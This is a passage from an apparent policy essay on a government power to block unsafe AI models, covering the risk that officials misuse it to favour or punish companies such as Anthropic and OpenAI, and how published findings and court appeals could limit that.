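Finally, a government might use the power to favor one company or punish another. The government's June letter to Anthropic gave no specific reasons, and OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major developer has. Even after the order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Published findings and quick court appeals would make misuse harder, though they would not prevent an administration from investigating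 its critics first. Such misuse would also undo the sanction's effect on safety teams, because leaders who believe that a stop depends on their relations with the White House will spend money on lobbyists instead of safety.
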